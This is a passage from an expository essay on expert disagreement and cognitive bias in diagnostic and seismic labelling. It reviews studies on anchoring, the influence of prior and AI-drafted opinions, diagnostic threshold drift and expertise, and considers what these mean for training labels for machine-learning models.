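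Some diagnostic cutoffs are explicit. Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, separated atypical ductal hyperplasia from ductal carcinoma in situ partly by size. They classified an abnormal growth as atypia if it was smaller than 2 millimetres and only partly filled two ducts, and as carcinoma in situ if it was larger or completely filled two ducts. In 610 cases that other doctors had sent for a second opinion, kappa between the original report and the specialist was 0.44 for atypical ductal hyperplasia and 0.47 for low-grade carcinoma in situ, the two diagnoses closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.68 for high-grade carcinoma in situ.

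Small differences in measurement can lead pathologists to put the same tumour in different classes. To guide lung cancer treatment, pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells that carry a protein called PD-L1, then classify the tumour using cut-offs at 1% and 50%. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists' estimates for 199 tumours differed by only 8 percentage points on average, but all three chose the same class for just 62% of the tumours. A dataset that kept the percentages would show that the three nearly agreed on many tumours that the class labels record as disputed.

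Changing the boundary between diagnostic classes can also change labels without anyone looking at a slide again. The eighth edition of the *AJCC Cancer Staging Manual*, which doctors use to classify tumours, lowered the thickness limit between two classes of invasive melanoma from 1.0 to 0.8 millimetres. It also stopped considering dividing cells, which pathologists find hard to count reliably. Elmore, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, applied the old and new rules to the readings from M-Path. Of the 61 melanomas the panel had put in the more serious class, 19 (31%) moved to the less serious one. Agreement with the panel on the less serious class rose from 44% to 54%.

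A continuum explains only part of the disagreement. When M-Path pathologists changed their own diagnosis on the second reading, 70% of the changes were to a neighbouring class, as expected for cases near the boundary between two classes, but 30% were of two classes or more. In 44 of the 1,506 readings that were class I the first time, the same pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma the second time. Those changes look more like slips, or like uncertainty about what kind of growth it was.

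Experts sometimes disagree about which categories should exist. In *Variability in the Histopathological Diagnosis of Non-Melanocytic Lesions Excised to Exclude Melanoma* (2021), Katz, Azzi and colleagues asked five skin pathologists to diagnose 44 skin growths that were not made of pigment cells. All five agreed on whether the seven most distinctive growths, such as cysts and basal cell carcinomas, were benign or malignant. They often gave different names to other benign growths, such as seborrheic keratosis and large cell acanthoma, partly because specialists have never settled whether large cell acanthoma is a separate condition. Katz and colleagues suggest that using a single name for this whole group might be more honest, but worry that it could prevent an AI system from finding distinctions that pathologists have missed.

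A diagnostic category can be useful even if it has no natural boundary. Women with atypia have a higher risk of later invasive breast cancer, so the diagnosis is informative. But when a case is near the cutoff, there may be no better basis than convention for deciding whether it is atypia, and a model trained on the label learns where a particular panel put the cutoff.

### Experts scored against other experts

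Most of these studies have no independent way to establish the correct diagnosis. The 48% figure for atypia in the breast study, for example, measures only how often ordinary pathologists matched three specialists. The researchers acknowledged that they had no evidence that the specialists' classifications predicted patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' did. Developers may still treat such a reference as the truth. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* uses expert consensus diagnoses of 240 breast biopsies to develop an automated classifier, and 128 of its 428 labelled regions are atypia.

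Elmore and colleagues tried to address this problem by scoring the M-Path readings against three references: the expert panel, the most common diagnosis among participants with specialist training in skin pathology, and the most common diagnosis among all participants. In the three middle classes, more than 40% of the readings differed from the reference, whichever one they used. An unusual panel therefore probably didn't cause the disagreement, but all three references are still opinions about the same slides.

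The same term can mean different things depending on the reference. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten trainee radiologists' sensitivity rose from 72.0% to 82.3% with AI assistance. Sensitivity usually means the share of real cancers that a reader detects, but here, as Cîrlig and colleagues point out, it means the share of breasts considered suspicious by two experts that the trainees also considered suspicious. The trainees' judgments moved closer to the experts', but we cannot tell from these figures whether the trainees would have found more cancers.

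The mammography studies that compare readers with later diagnoses are the main exceptions. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026), for example, checks 21 readers' graded suspicion scores for 32,980 women against the cancers diagnosed within two years. In LIDC-IDRI, far fewer patients have an independent diagnosis. After *Lung cancer diagnosis using deep attention‐based multiple instance learning and radiomics* excluded patients without a known diagnosis, and nodules under 3 millimetres, 110 of the 1,010 patients remained. Three quarters of them had cancer, so the patients with a confirmed diagnosis were probably not typical of the collection.

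## How first ideas and earlier opinions pull experts the same way

Readers may agree because the image is clear, or because something besides the image has led them all to the same answer. Psychologists have described several habits of thought that can cause the second kind of agreement. Anchoring is staying too close to a first idea or an earlier opinion when later evidence should change it. Availability bias is treating something as likely because examples come easily to mind. Confirmation bias is giving more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give an example of confirmation bias in which a patient's doctor suspects a harmless lump, and the radiologist finds a round, smooth-edged mass but overlooks faint signs that it may be malignant.

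Experts need mental shortcuts to do their work. Wilson, Bond and Shipley (2019), in *How can geologic decision-making under uncertainty be improved?*, note that quick judgements based on experience usually lead to good decisions. But several readers can take the same shortcut on a case where it fails, and so agree on a wrong label.

### A first choice on a seismic image

Interpreters often work with seismic images stretched vertically, because a section drawn to its true proportions fits poorly on a screen. Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Fault interpretation in seismic reflection data*, tested whether the stretching changes what people see. They gave 161 students in Britain, France and Spain a 15-kilometre section from the Browse Basin, off north-western Australia, stretched by a factor of two or four, chosen at random. The students had to mark the main faults, then draw a layer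 of sediment to show how the faults had moved it.

After the team set aside blank, unclear and mixed drawings, 119 remained. The faults sloped down to the right in 67 (56%) and to the left in 52. In 91 drawings the team could also tell which way the rock had moved. The rock above a normal fault has slid down, a sign of stretching, while compression has pushed up the rock above a reverse fault.

| Direction in which the faults slope | Normal | Reverse |
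|---|---|---|
| Left | 35 (97%) | 1 (3%) |
| Right | 24 (44%) | 31 (56%) |

The amount of stretching mattered much less. About a third of the students drew reverse faults whichever version they saw, and 53% of the faults sloped right in one version and 59% in the other.

The image contains strong, continuous bands that slope to the right, crossed by a messier pattern that slopes to the left. Students who took the bands for layers had to look for faults in the messier pattern, where the geometry made them normal faults. Students who took the bands for faults had trouble fitting in any layers, and often drew the layers straight across visible bands. Alcalde and colleagues found no sign that these students reconsidered their choice of faults, and attributed this to anchoring.

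The evidence for anchoring is indirect, because the team saw only finished drawings and could not be sure of the order in which each student worked. The 97% figure is weak evidence by itself, because a left-sloping reverse fault would have contradicted the image so plainly that almost nobody could have drawn one. The layers drawn across visible bands are better evidence. All the participants were students, and professionals might be quicker to start again.

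In the published interpretation of this section, normal faults slope to the left. If that is right, a vote among the students would have produced the wrong direction. Their later choices would not have exposed the mistake, because those choices depended on the first. A training set might record the fault, the layer and the type of movement as three separate labels, but an interpreter who gets the first wrong will probably get the others wrong too.

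A more direct test of anchoring is to give people new evidence after they have finished. According to Alcalde and colleagues, Rankey and Mitchell did this in their early experiment, in 2003, by giving six interpreters additional well data and asking them to reassess their work. Most saw no need for substantial changes, although the new data did not fit the rock porosity their interpretations had implied. Six people are too few to show how common this is.

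An idea has to come to mind before anyone can become anchored to it. Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2017) counted the faults illustrated in ten geology textbooks for *The importance of structural model availability on seismic interpretation*. They found 429 normal faults, 380 reverse faults and 126 strike-slip faults, but only 11 that showed inversion. They also had about 70 master's students in Aberdeen interpret a seismic section before and after a two-week course with more varied examples. The share of inversion interpretations rose from 23% to 39%, while reverse-fault interpretations fell from 26% to 12%.

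The team did not score the interpretations as right or wrong, so the course may have changed what came to mind without making the students more accurate. The study also had no comparison group, and students who had just had a lesson on inversion may have been looking for it. The textbooks don't fully explain the first interpretations either, because inversion made up about 1% of the faults in the textbooks but 23% of the first interpretations. Still, people who learned from the same books are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

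### A colleague's diagnosis

In medicine, the first idea often comes from another doctor. In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) tested an extreme case. They showed radiologists a percentage that a computer had picked at random, and told them it was a colleague's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram showed cancer. The radiologists gave their own estimate before looking at the mammogram and a final estimate afterward.

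The final estimates were no more accurate than guesses. Branch and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a mammogram with cancer gets a higher estimate than one without. Guessing gives about 0.5. The AUC was 0.46 for the 12 radiologists in the first experiment and 0.48 for the 15 in the second. When the second group saw a blank in place of the number, their AUC was 0.71.

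The effect in a clinic is probably smaller. This was a pilot study in which each radiologist read only about a dozen mammograms, some for a fifth of a second, and fewer than half specialised in mammography. Having to give an estimate before seeing the image may also have encouraged the radiologists to commit to the number.

A larger trial led by Joann Elmore, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), used real diagnoses. In it, 149 dermatopathologists, who specialise in diagnosing skin samples, each diagnosed 18 biopsies of pigment-cell growths, then did so again at least a year later. For a random subset of cases in the second round, the researchers showed participants another dermatopathologist's diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than the participant's own first one. For the other cases, they told participants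 that no earlier diagnosis was available. The comparison was necessary because pathologists often change their diagnoses without prompting, as M-Path had shown.

Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise their own as those who saw none. Those who saw a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to lower theirs. Even when participants' first diagnosis was correct by the consensus reference, seeing a more severe diagnosis almost doubled their risk of changing to a more severe, incorrect one, according to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*.

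Before the trial, 31% of the participants had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them. MDedge reports that these participants lowered their diagnoses about as readily as the others. They were somewhat less inclined to raise them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial shows that an earlier diagnosis strongly influences doctors, but not that seeing one makes them less accurate overall. The trial always showed participants a diagnosis that differed from their own, so anyone who had been right saw a wrong one. In practice, the earlier diagnosis is often correct.

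*Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of getting second opinions on 100 skin biopsies. In one, three dermatopathologists read each case independently. In the other, the second saw the first one's diagnosis and the third saw both. The final diagnosis was the majority's choice, or the middle of the three diagnostic classes if all three differed.

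| | Independent readers | Readers who saw earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the expert reference | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agreed | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, when the final diagnosis was wrong | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Both methods did slightly better than single readers, who matched the reference 65.3% of the time. Seeing earlier diagnoses increased agreement by about ten percentage points but made almost no difference to accuracy, presumably because it moved about as many readers away from the right answer as towards it.

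Agreement among readers who have seen each other's answers is therefore weaker evidence that the label is right. Based on the figures in the table, a unanimous diagnosis was wrong roughly 12% of the time when readers worked independently and 15% when they had seen earlier answers. Matching both earlier diagnoses also raised the third reader's confidence by 0.56 points on a six-point scale.

### Suggestions from an AI system

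A colleague's opinion usually reaches only the next few readers, but an AI system can give everyone the same suggestion. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to score both breasts on 15 mammograms using the BI-RADS scale. The researchers wrote the 30 "AI" suggestions themselves and made 8 of them wrong, usually by one point.

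The radiologists chose the correct score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Differences between the cases could explain some of this gap, because the team did not test the same breasts with both right and wrong suggestions. But the radiologists' average errors also followed the size and direction of the errors planted in the suggestions, on all but one of the breasts for which the team reports this comparison. They erred most where the suggestion was two points too high or too low. If these scores had been used as training labels, the labels would have contained the AI's mistakes as errors shared across the panel.

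A real AI system can also change how cautious its users are. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists read each case and discussed it if either had flagged it. They did this first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

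| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled or flagged | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Women without cancer cleared | 67% | 86% | 96% |

With AI, the radiologists' results moved closer to the system's own. They detected 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had caught. Their false alarms also fell from 124 to 53, which could outweigh the missed cancers in ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer. The radiologists always read without AI first, so something else could also have changed between the two rounds.

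The AI's influence was strongest on doubtful cases. One reader withdrew a flag on 66 mammograms and the other on 102. In all but seven of these 168 withdrawals, the reader had originally put the case in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion. A suggestion thus seems to have the most effect on cases where independent readers would be most likely to disagree, which are the cases that lead to contested labels.

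### Information about the patient

Shared information should sometimes bring readers closer together. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, Ferrara, Argenyi and colleagues (2009) asked ten pathologists to diagnose 99 suspicious skin growths in five steps. The pathologists first saw only the slide, then received the patient's age and sex and the growth's location, then the clinical diagnosis, then a photograph, and finally a close-up taken with a skin microscope.

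The number of unanimous cases rose from 36 to 51, and kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.67. However, the number of cases on which at least seven of the ten pathologists agreed rose only from 89 to 91. Agreement rose partly because pathologists stopped answering "unknown", an answer they gave 32 times at the start and once at the end. Of the 87 changes of diagnosis, 49 followed the first and simplest information, which was the patient's age and sex and the position of the growth.

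One of the growths came from the leg of a 20-year-old woman. When ten pathologists saw only the slide, three diagnosed melanoma and seven diagnosed a harmless mole. Once they had all the information, all ten called it harmless.

Ferrara and colleagues think it likely that knowing more about the patient improves the diagnosis, but they had no reference standard to test this. Age is real evidence, since some growths that are usually harmless in children are more worrying in adults. But Ferrara and colleagues also describe a rule of thumb based on age, a tendency to call almost all spitzoid growths harmless in children and many of them melanoma in adults. If every pathologist on a panel follows that rule, they will agree on the wrong diagnosis for the exceptions. Some of the increase in agreement may also have come from looking at the slides again, since no comparison group reconsidered them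 without new information.

### The same slides twenty years later

A whole profession can also change its threshold for a diagnosis. For *Increased diagnosis of thin superficial spreading melanomas* (2012), researchers retrieved 40 slides from 1988 to 1990 at Massachusetts General Hospital. The original pathologists had diagnosed 29 as severely atypical moles and 11 as thin melanomas. According to Elder's *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* (2024), pathologists who reread the slides without knowing the earlier diagnoses classified about a third of those first diagnosed as moles as melanoma.

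The "third" probably counts individual readings, because a majority of the new readers diagnosed melanoma in only 4 of the 29 lesions first diagnosed as moles, according to Medical Xpress' *Pathologists tend to reclassify prior nonmalignant* (2012). The change still went in one direction, because a majority confirmed all 11 melanomas. If the readers had merely been inconsistent, they would probably have reclassified some of the melanomas as moles. But the sample was small, and the moles were already borderline cases.

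Pathologists may have become better at recognising early melanoma, which would mean the old labels missed some cancers. Or they may have lowered their threshold and now diagnose cancer in growths that would never have harmed anyone. The slides look the same either way.

Evidence from outside the slides gives more support to the lower threshold. Elder points out that melanoma diagnoses have risen steeply over 50 years, while deaths changed little until effective drugs for advanced disease arrived. If the extra diagnoses had mainly been dangerous melanomas caught earlier, deaths should also have risen, because doctors would have missed some similar ones. *Melanoma epidemic* describes a rise in diagnoses almost entirely in the earliest stage of the disease, while deaths rose only from 2.16 to 2.54 per 100,000 people a year. It concludes that pathologists had probably begun to classify benign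 growths as melanoma.

Elder also cites 161 patients whose melanomas had not started to grow downwards into the skin, all of whom survived for ten years. This is weaker evidence, because doctors had removed the growths, which may have saved some of the patients. Elder accepts that early detection must have stopped some real melanomas but doubts that it explains most of the increase.

Under either explanation, similar growths in a training set could have different labels depending on the year of diagnosis. A panel of today's pathologists would label them more consistently, but only because its members share the current threshold, which may be too low.

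### Influences that scatter readers and influences that move them together

Whether an outside influence causes random or shared error depends largely on how many readers it reaches. Branch and colleagues generated a new random number for every reading, so two radiologists looking at the same mammogram would usually have seen different numbers, and averaging many estimates would have removed much of the effect. Averaging also helps when a radiologist overestimates the risk of cancer because of a recent, memorable patient, since colleagues will remember other patients.

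Textbooks, the patient's age, an AI suggestion and a profession's current threshold can influence every member of a panel in the same way. So can knowing where a seismic section comes from. Alcalde and colleagues give the example of interpreters who hear that a section is from the North Sea, expect stretched rock and look for normal faults. Most of them will be right, but in a part of the basin where compression later reversed the stretching, they may all miss the reversal.

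An earlier diagnosis can turn a random error into a shared one. If the first pathologist makes a mistake and later pathologists see it, some of them will repeat it. This affects ordinary clinical records as well as labelling projects. Conti and colleagues note that in the MASAI trial, a large test of AI in mammography screening, the standard procedure used for comparison was unblinded double reading. If the second reader can see the first one's decision, their agreement is not the same as two independent opinions.

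### Ways to reduce the pull

The most direct remedy is to hide the earlier opinion. The radiologists in Branch's second experiment went from guessing to detecting many of the cancers when they no longer saw the number. In Kerr's comparison, blinding did not improve the final diagnoses, but it made agreement more informative. Kerr and colleagues suggest that doctors first read independently and then discuss the cases they disagree on, so they can still learn from one another. They did not test this combination, but the expert panel for the breast biopsies used it.

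Explaining the suggestion has been less successful. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists a heat map of the suspicious area, alone or with a chart of the features behind the suggestion. They showed others a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. None of this significantly affected their errors. In Branch's experiments, viewing time had no significant effect either.

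Alcalde and colleagues recommend making interpreters aware of their biases and collecting several opinions. Awareness alone looks like a weak defence, since dermatopathologists in Elmore's trial who considered themselves immune were still swayed. Wilson and colleagues distinguish between training decision-makers and changing the conditions they work in. The medical experiments mostly favour changing the conditions. The Aberdeen course is some evidence for training, since it widened the range of structures students considered, but it did not test whether they would give up a wrong first idea.

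### Labels drafted by AI

Labelling projects can save time by having an AI model draft labels for experts to correct. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, two radiologists took an average of 13 seconds to read a mammogram with AI support, down from 21 seconds without it. But the draft gives every expert the same starting point, usually before they have formed their own opinion, so three experts could approve the same mistaken outline and appear to agree perfectly.

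The risk is greatest for contested labels, because readers are most likely to defer when a case is doubtful. If developers also test the drafting model against the corrected labels, every mistake that the experts left in place counts as a correct answer.

These experiments concerned diagnosis, and experts asked to find a model's mistakes may be more careful than doctors who use it for advice. A project can measure how much the model's draft labels influence experts by withholding them from a random share of cases, as Elmore's trial withheld earlier diagnoses. If experts who work without a draft produce noticeably different labels from experts who correct one, the draft has influenced the result.

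## What expertise improves and what it leaves unchanged

A project that wants fewer label errors could hire better readers, but years of experience are a poor guide to choosing them. In the 2007 seismic experiment, geoscientists with more than 15 years' experience did no better than students. Knowledge of the relevant subject seems to help more. In *What makes an expert effective at interpreting seismic images?*, Bond, Lunn and colleagues (2012) analysed the answers of 184 participants from that experiment, all of whom considered themselves at least proficient in structural geology, the study of how rocks deform.

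Just over a third of these experts identified inversion, the correct answer, compared with 21% of all 412 participants. This implies that only about one in ten participants outside the expert group was right. So expertise helped a good deal, but most of the experts still missed the answer.

Those with a master's degree or a doctorate did significantly better, however many years they had worked. Technique made a larger difference, according to the breakdown that Bond, Johnson and Ellis published alongside their borehole experiment:

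| What the expert did | Number of experts | Share who found inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Marked features such as faults | 170 | 37% |
| Traced layers | 118 | 45% |
| Added arrows or labels | 61 | 51% |
| Wrote a description | 25 | 44% |
| Showed how the structure had evolved | 18 | 94% |

The 18 people in the last row left some sign of having thought about the order of events, such as a series of sketches or numbered stages. They were about three times as likely to be right as the other experts, at 94% against roughly 30%. Bond, Johnson and Ellis say a correct answer was 40 times more likely with this technique, but their figure of 40.51 is an odds ratio. It compares odds of 17 to 1 with odds of about 0.4 to 1, and odds can differ far more than probabilities do.

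Bond, Johnson and Ellis suspect that experts do better largely because they use better techniques. Results from the full set of 412 participants offer some support. Of these, 28 people showed how the structure had evolved, and 24 of them were right. Ten of the 28 were not experts, and seven of those ten found inversion. This is a very small group, but they did about twice as well as the experts as a whole.

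### Why thinking about history helps

A drawing of faults and layers can look convincing even if no sequence of movements could have produced it. Bond describes a test for this called restoration. The interpreter undoes the movement on each fault, starting with the most recent, and checks that the layers return to their original positions without gaps or overlaps.

A simpler check would have worked on the 2007 image. An interpreter who follows a layer across the whole section can see the level at which it lay before the rock deformed. In the middle of the image, some rock lies below that level, which implies stretching, and some lies above it, which implies compression, and only inversion explains both. Participants could even have matched the layers directly by bending the paper round until its two edges met.

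This may partly explain why 69% of the 19 geologists in the borehole experiment found inversion. All 19 connected each layer from one borehole to the next, as the task required, whereas only half the people who saw the seismic image traced any layers. Of those who did, 34% found inversion, compared with about one in ten of those who didn't. Since 34% is still far below 69%, something else must have helped too, such as the faults the researchers had already identified. Bond, Johnson and Ellis also suggest that the blank space between boreholes makes people question each connection, while a seismic image can seem self-explanatory. They recommend showing interpreters the boreholes first and the seismic image later.

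In the borehole group, only three of the seven people who interpreted data every day found inversion, compared with ten of the twelve who did so less often. The daily interpreters did not describe themselves as specialists, and Bond, Johnson and Ellis infer that mining companies leave much of this work to junior staff.

None of this proves that thinking about geological history leads people to the right answer. They may have recognised inversion first, then sketched the history because inversion gave them something interesting to draw. To test this, researchers would need to run an experiment in which they choose which participants think about history.

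### A randomised trial of one instruction

Macrae, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation*, ran such an experiment after a large survey. In the survey, 763 geoscientists interpreted a real image from the North Sea, and the team analysed the responses of the 444 with enough relevant experience. Nobody knows the true structure, so the team asked five leading experts to interpret the image separately and list the features that mattered most to their interpretation. Each expert listed six to nine. A participant's score was the number of features they shared with the expert they matched best, and the median score was three.

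The team then estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of a higher score, with the others held constant:

| Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about geological time | 4.46 | 2.48–8.00 |
| Drew an explanatory sketch | 3.76 | 1.23–11.49 |
| Specialist in structural geology (compared with basic knowledge) | 3.25 | 1.80–5.87 |
| Wrote about geological processes | 2.70 | 1.55–4.72 |
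| Used seismic images at least weekly (compared with yearly or never) | 2.33 | 1.38–3.95 |
| Worked mainly for a major oil company | 1.81 | 1.17–2.79 |

Writing about geological time could be as simple as noting that a layer of sediment formed while a nearby fault was moving. This factor has the highest odds ratio, but its confidence interval overlaps heavily with the one for specialists, so the survey does not establish which mattered more. Time spent on the image made no significant difference. Macrae, Bond and colleagues' *Uncertainty in Geoscience Interpretation*, an earlier account of the survey that counts six reference experts, reports that education made no significant difference either. That finding conflicts with the 2012 result, so a doctorate is a doubtful criterion for choosing interpreters.

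For the experiment, the team recruited 49 geoscientists from four oil and gas companies. Managers who did not know the hypothesis divided them at random into two groups with roughly equal experience. Both groups had 35 minutes to interpret the image from the survey. The control group received the same instructions as the survey participants. The test group received those instructions plus a request to focus on how the geology had evolved and to summarise that evolution in writing.

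The test group scored 4.12 on average, 62% higher than the control group's 2.54 (p = 0.002). The test group had less experience, with a median of 14 years versus 20.5, and finished sooner, in a median of 22.5 minutes versus 30.

Even in the test group, only 14 of the 25 people described the evolution. They averaged 4.71 and the other 11 averaged 3.36, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the control group, 83% said afterwards that they had considered the evolution, but only one person had left any evidence of it. The others may have thought about it without writing anything down, but if so, thinking about it did little for their scores.

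The trial's main weakness is that it scored participants on their similarity to the experts, so the instruction may have led them to reason more like experts without bringing them closer to the real geology. The written summaries may also have made features easier for the scorers to recognise. The 2012 study didn't have to rely on similarity to experts because its authors knew the correct answer, but they didn't randomly assign participants to a technique. Since the two studies have different weaknesses and both support the technique, the case for it is fairly good.

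The five experts produced five different interpretations, all geologically possible. Four saw a stretched structure and one did not. Checking the history can rule out impossible interpretations, but when several possible ones remain, the choice still depends on the interpreter's conceptual model.

### Specialists and the threshold for melanoma

In pathology, specialist training makes diagnoses more consistent but also changes the diagnostic threshold. *Pathologist Characteristics Associated with Accuracy and Reproducibility of Melanocytic Skin Lesion Interpretation* (Elder, Piepkorn and colleagues, 2018) used the M-Path readings to identify which pathologists agreed most often with the expert panel. Specialist training in skin pathology raised the odds of agreement by 41%, at least five years' experience by 22%, and a caseload of 60 or more pigment-cell growths a month by 18%.

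Long careers do not explain the specialists' advantage. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, which covers the same 187 pathologists, only 12% of the dermatopathologists had at least 20 years' experience with these growths, compared with 42% of the general pathologists. However, the growths made up a larger share of the dermatopathologists' caseload.

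Specialists, and pathologists with at least five years' experience, were also more likely to repeat their own diagnosis when they saw the same slide again months later. This is good evidence that expertise reduces random error, because this comparison doesn't depend on the panel's diagnosis.

Specialists' higher agreement with the panel is harder to interpret. They agreed more often because they gave fewer diagnoses that were less serious than the panel's. No characteristic that Elder and colleagues examined significantly affected how often pathologists gave diagnoses more serious than the panel's. The panel consisted of three dermatopathologists, so specialists may have agreed with it partly because they shared its threshold for calling a lesion serious.

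Other M-Path results suggest that specialists do have a lower threshold for diagnosing melanoma. Elder reports that when a growth could be either a severely atypical mole or a thin melanoma, dermatopathologists more often called it melanoma, while general surgical pathologists, who examine many kinds of tissue, more often called it a mole. According to The Hospitalist, the difference in how often the two groups diagnosed invasive melanoma came entirely from thin tumours without dividing cells. Among dermatopathologists, two common signs of seniority were associated with opposite tendencies. Those with larger caseloads tended to give more serious diagnoses, but those at academic centres had 39% lower odds of diagnosing invasive melanoma.

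Patient outcomes give some reason to doubt the lower threshold. Elder cites a group of almost 1,000 patients under 44 whose thin melanomas had grown only slightly into the deeper skin. None died of melanoma within seven years, although surgery may have saved some of them. Many specialists have doubts too. PracticeUpdate's *Dermatopathologist Perceptions of Melanocytic Skin Lesion Overdiagnosis and Association With Diagnostic Behaviors* describes a survey of 115 dermatopathologists. Half thought their profession diagnoses melanoma in situ too often, and a third thought the same of invasive melanoma.

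Mammography may show a similar pattern. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study, radiologists with up to ten years in their post had a sensitivity of 72.2%, compared with 53.3% for trainees. But radiologists who read 101–200 cases a week correctly cleared only 58.8% of the negative cases, compared with 74.6% for those who read 20 or fewer. The busiest readers may have been quicker to suspect cancer. These two differences were the only significant ones among many comparisons, so chance could also explain them.

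### When senior experts define the right answer

If senior experts supply the reference standard, readers who trained like them will score well whether or not the experts are right. Suppose a panel of specialists reads 100 borderline growths and calls 40 of them melanoma. Another specialist with the same threshold picks the same 40 and scores 100%. A general pathologist who calls only 15 of those 40 melanoma, and agrees with the panel that the other 60 are not, scores 75%.

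If only 10 of the growths were dangerous and everyone caught them, the specialists were wrong about 30 and the general pathologist about 5, so their true accuracy was 70% and 95%. If all 40 were dangerous, the specialists were right every time. The scores against the panel are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which group to hire.

Elder and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They had no information about the patients' outcomes, and they describe the panel's diagnosis as an imperfect, subjective substitute for the biological truth. In the seismic survey, Macrae and colleagues "deemed" interpretations closer to the experts' to be better. They reduced the problem somewhat by using five experts who disagreed and letting participants match any of them, but an error shared by all five would still have counted as correct.

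The same circularity can affect laboratory tests. Elder notes that researchers have mostly judged molecular markers for borderline growths by whether they match expert diagnoses and rarely by whether they predict deaths. A marker that reproduces the experts' threshold would look accurate even if the threshold were wrong.

### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) offers a way to judge experts without relying on other experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of expert intuition, and Klein had studied its successes. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed that trusting intuition requires an environment with regular patterns and an expert who has had a chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* explains that people need experience with immediate and accurate feedback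 to learn such patterns.

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care units who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers who interviewed the nurses found signs that were not yet in the medical literature. By contrast, when Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

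All three interpretive sciences have regular patterns, at least in clear cases. They differ more in feedback.

**Seismic interpretation** has the weakest feedback. A borehole may be drilled years after the interpretation, if at all. Bond cites a structure in the Niger Delta where a side branch drilled from an existing well changed both the geologists' model and their petroleum estimate. Few people learn from such cases, because companies have published very few accounts of interpretations that led to commercial failure.

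Screening radiology comes closest to meeting both conditions. When a radiologist recalls a woman, further tests usually show fairly soon whether she has cancer. Missed cancers may take a year or more to appear, and the radiologist learns from them only if the programme reports them back.

Pathologists get reasonable feedback on obvious cancers but very little on borderline growths, and what they get is more likely to reveal a missed cancer than a false alarm. A patient whose melanoma was called a mole may return with advanced disease, but when a harmless mole is called melanoma, a surgeon removes it and the patient stays healthy, which looks like successful treatment. Experience could therefore lead pathologists to lower their threshold for diagnosing melanoma without ever showing them that they had lowered it too far. A colleague's second opinion arrives sooner than the patient's outcome,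 but pathologists who learn from it are learning to agree with the colleague, who may also be wrong.

Reputation cannot replace this kind of feedback. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers often identify experts by asking their peers, and they accept this method when the peers' opinion reflects objective success. Firefighters can see how far a fire spread under each captain, but pathologists rarely have comparable evidence of how well a colleague diagnosed a borderline mole.

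### Choosing readers and instructing them

Projects recruiting labellers should therefore ask what each candidate's reputation is based on. How well a radiologist's past readings matched later cancer diagnoses is more informative than a title or years of service. Where no such record exists, specialist training still helps, because it makes readers more consistent and probably reduces serious mistakes. But hiring only dermatopathologists means adopting their threshold for diagnosing melanoma. That threshold suits a model meant to reproduce a specialist's diagnosis better than one meant to find the growths that would kill the patient.

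The project should also give as much thought to its instructions as to its recruitment. In the workshops, asking participants to write down the geological history improved their scores and took no extra time. The account has to be written, because nearly everyone in the control group believed they were already considering the history. It also lets a later reader see why someone chose a label.

The medical studies compared different kinds of doctor but did not test whether a similar instruction would help them, such as asking pathologists to list the features for and against melanoma before choosing a class. Macrae and colleagues recommend that companies run controlled trials on their own data. A labelling project could do the same by giving the instruction to a random half of its readers, ideally on cases where it knows the answer from something other than expert opinion.

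## What a model learns from expert labels

Training software receives only the images and labels for each case. A pathologist's hesitation, an interpreter's account of how the rock moved, and even the correct answer can influence the model only if someone has turned them into labels.

### Why the output approaches the readers' labels

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the label, averaged over the training images. For each image, the model outputs a probability *q* that the label is, for example, "malignant". The loss is −log *q* if the label is "malignant" and −log(1 − *q*) if it is "benign". A confident output therefore has a small loss when it matches the label and a large one when it doesn't.

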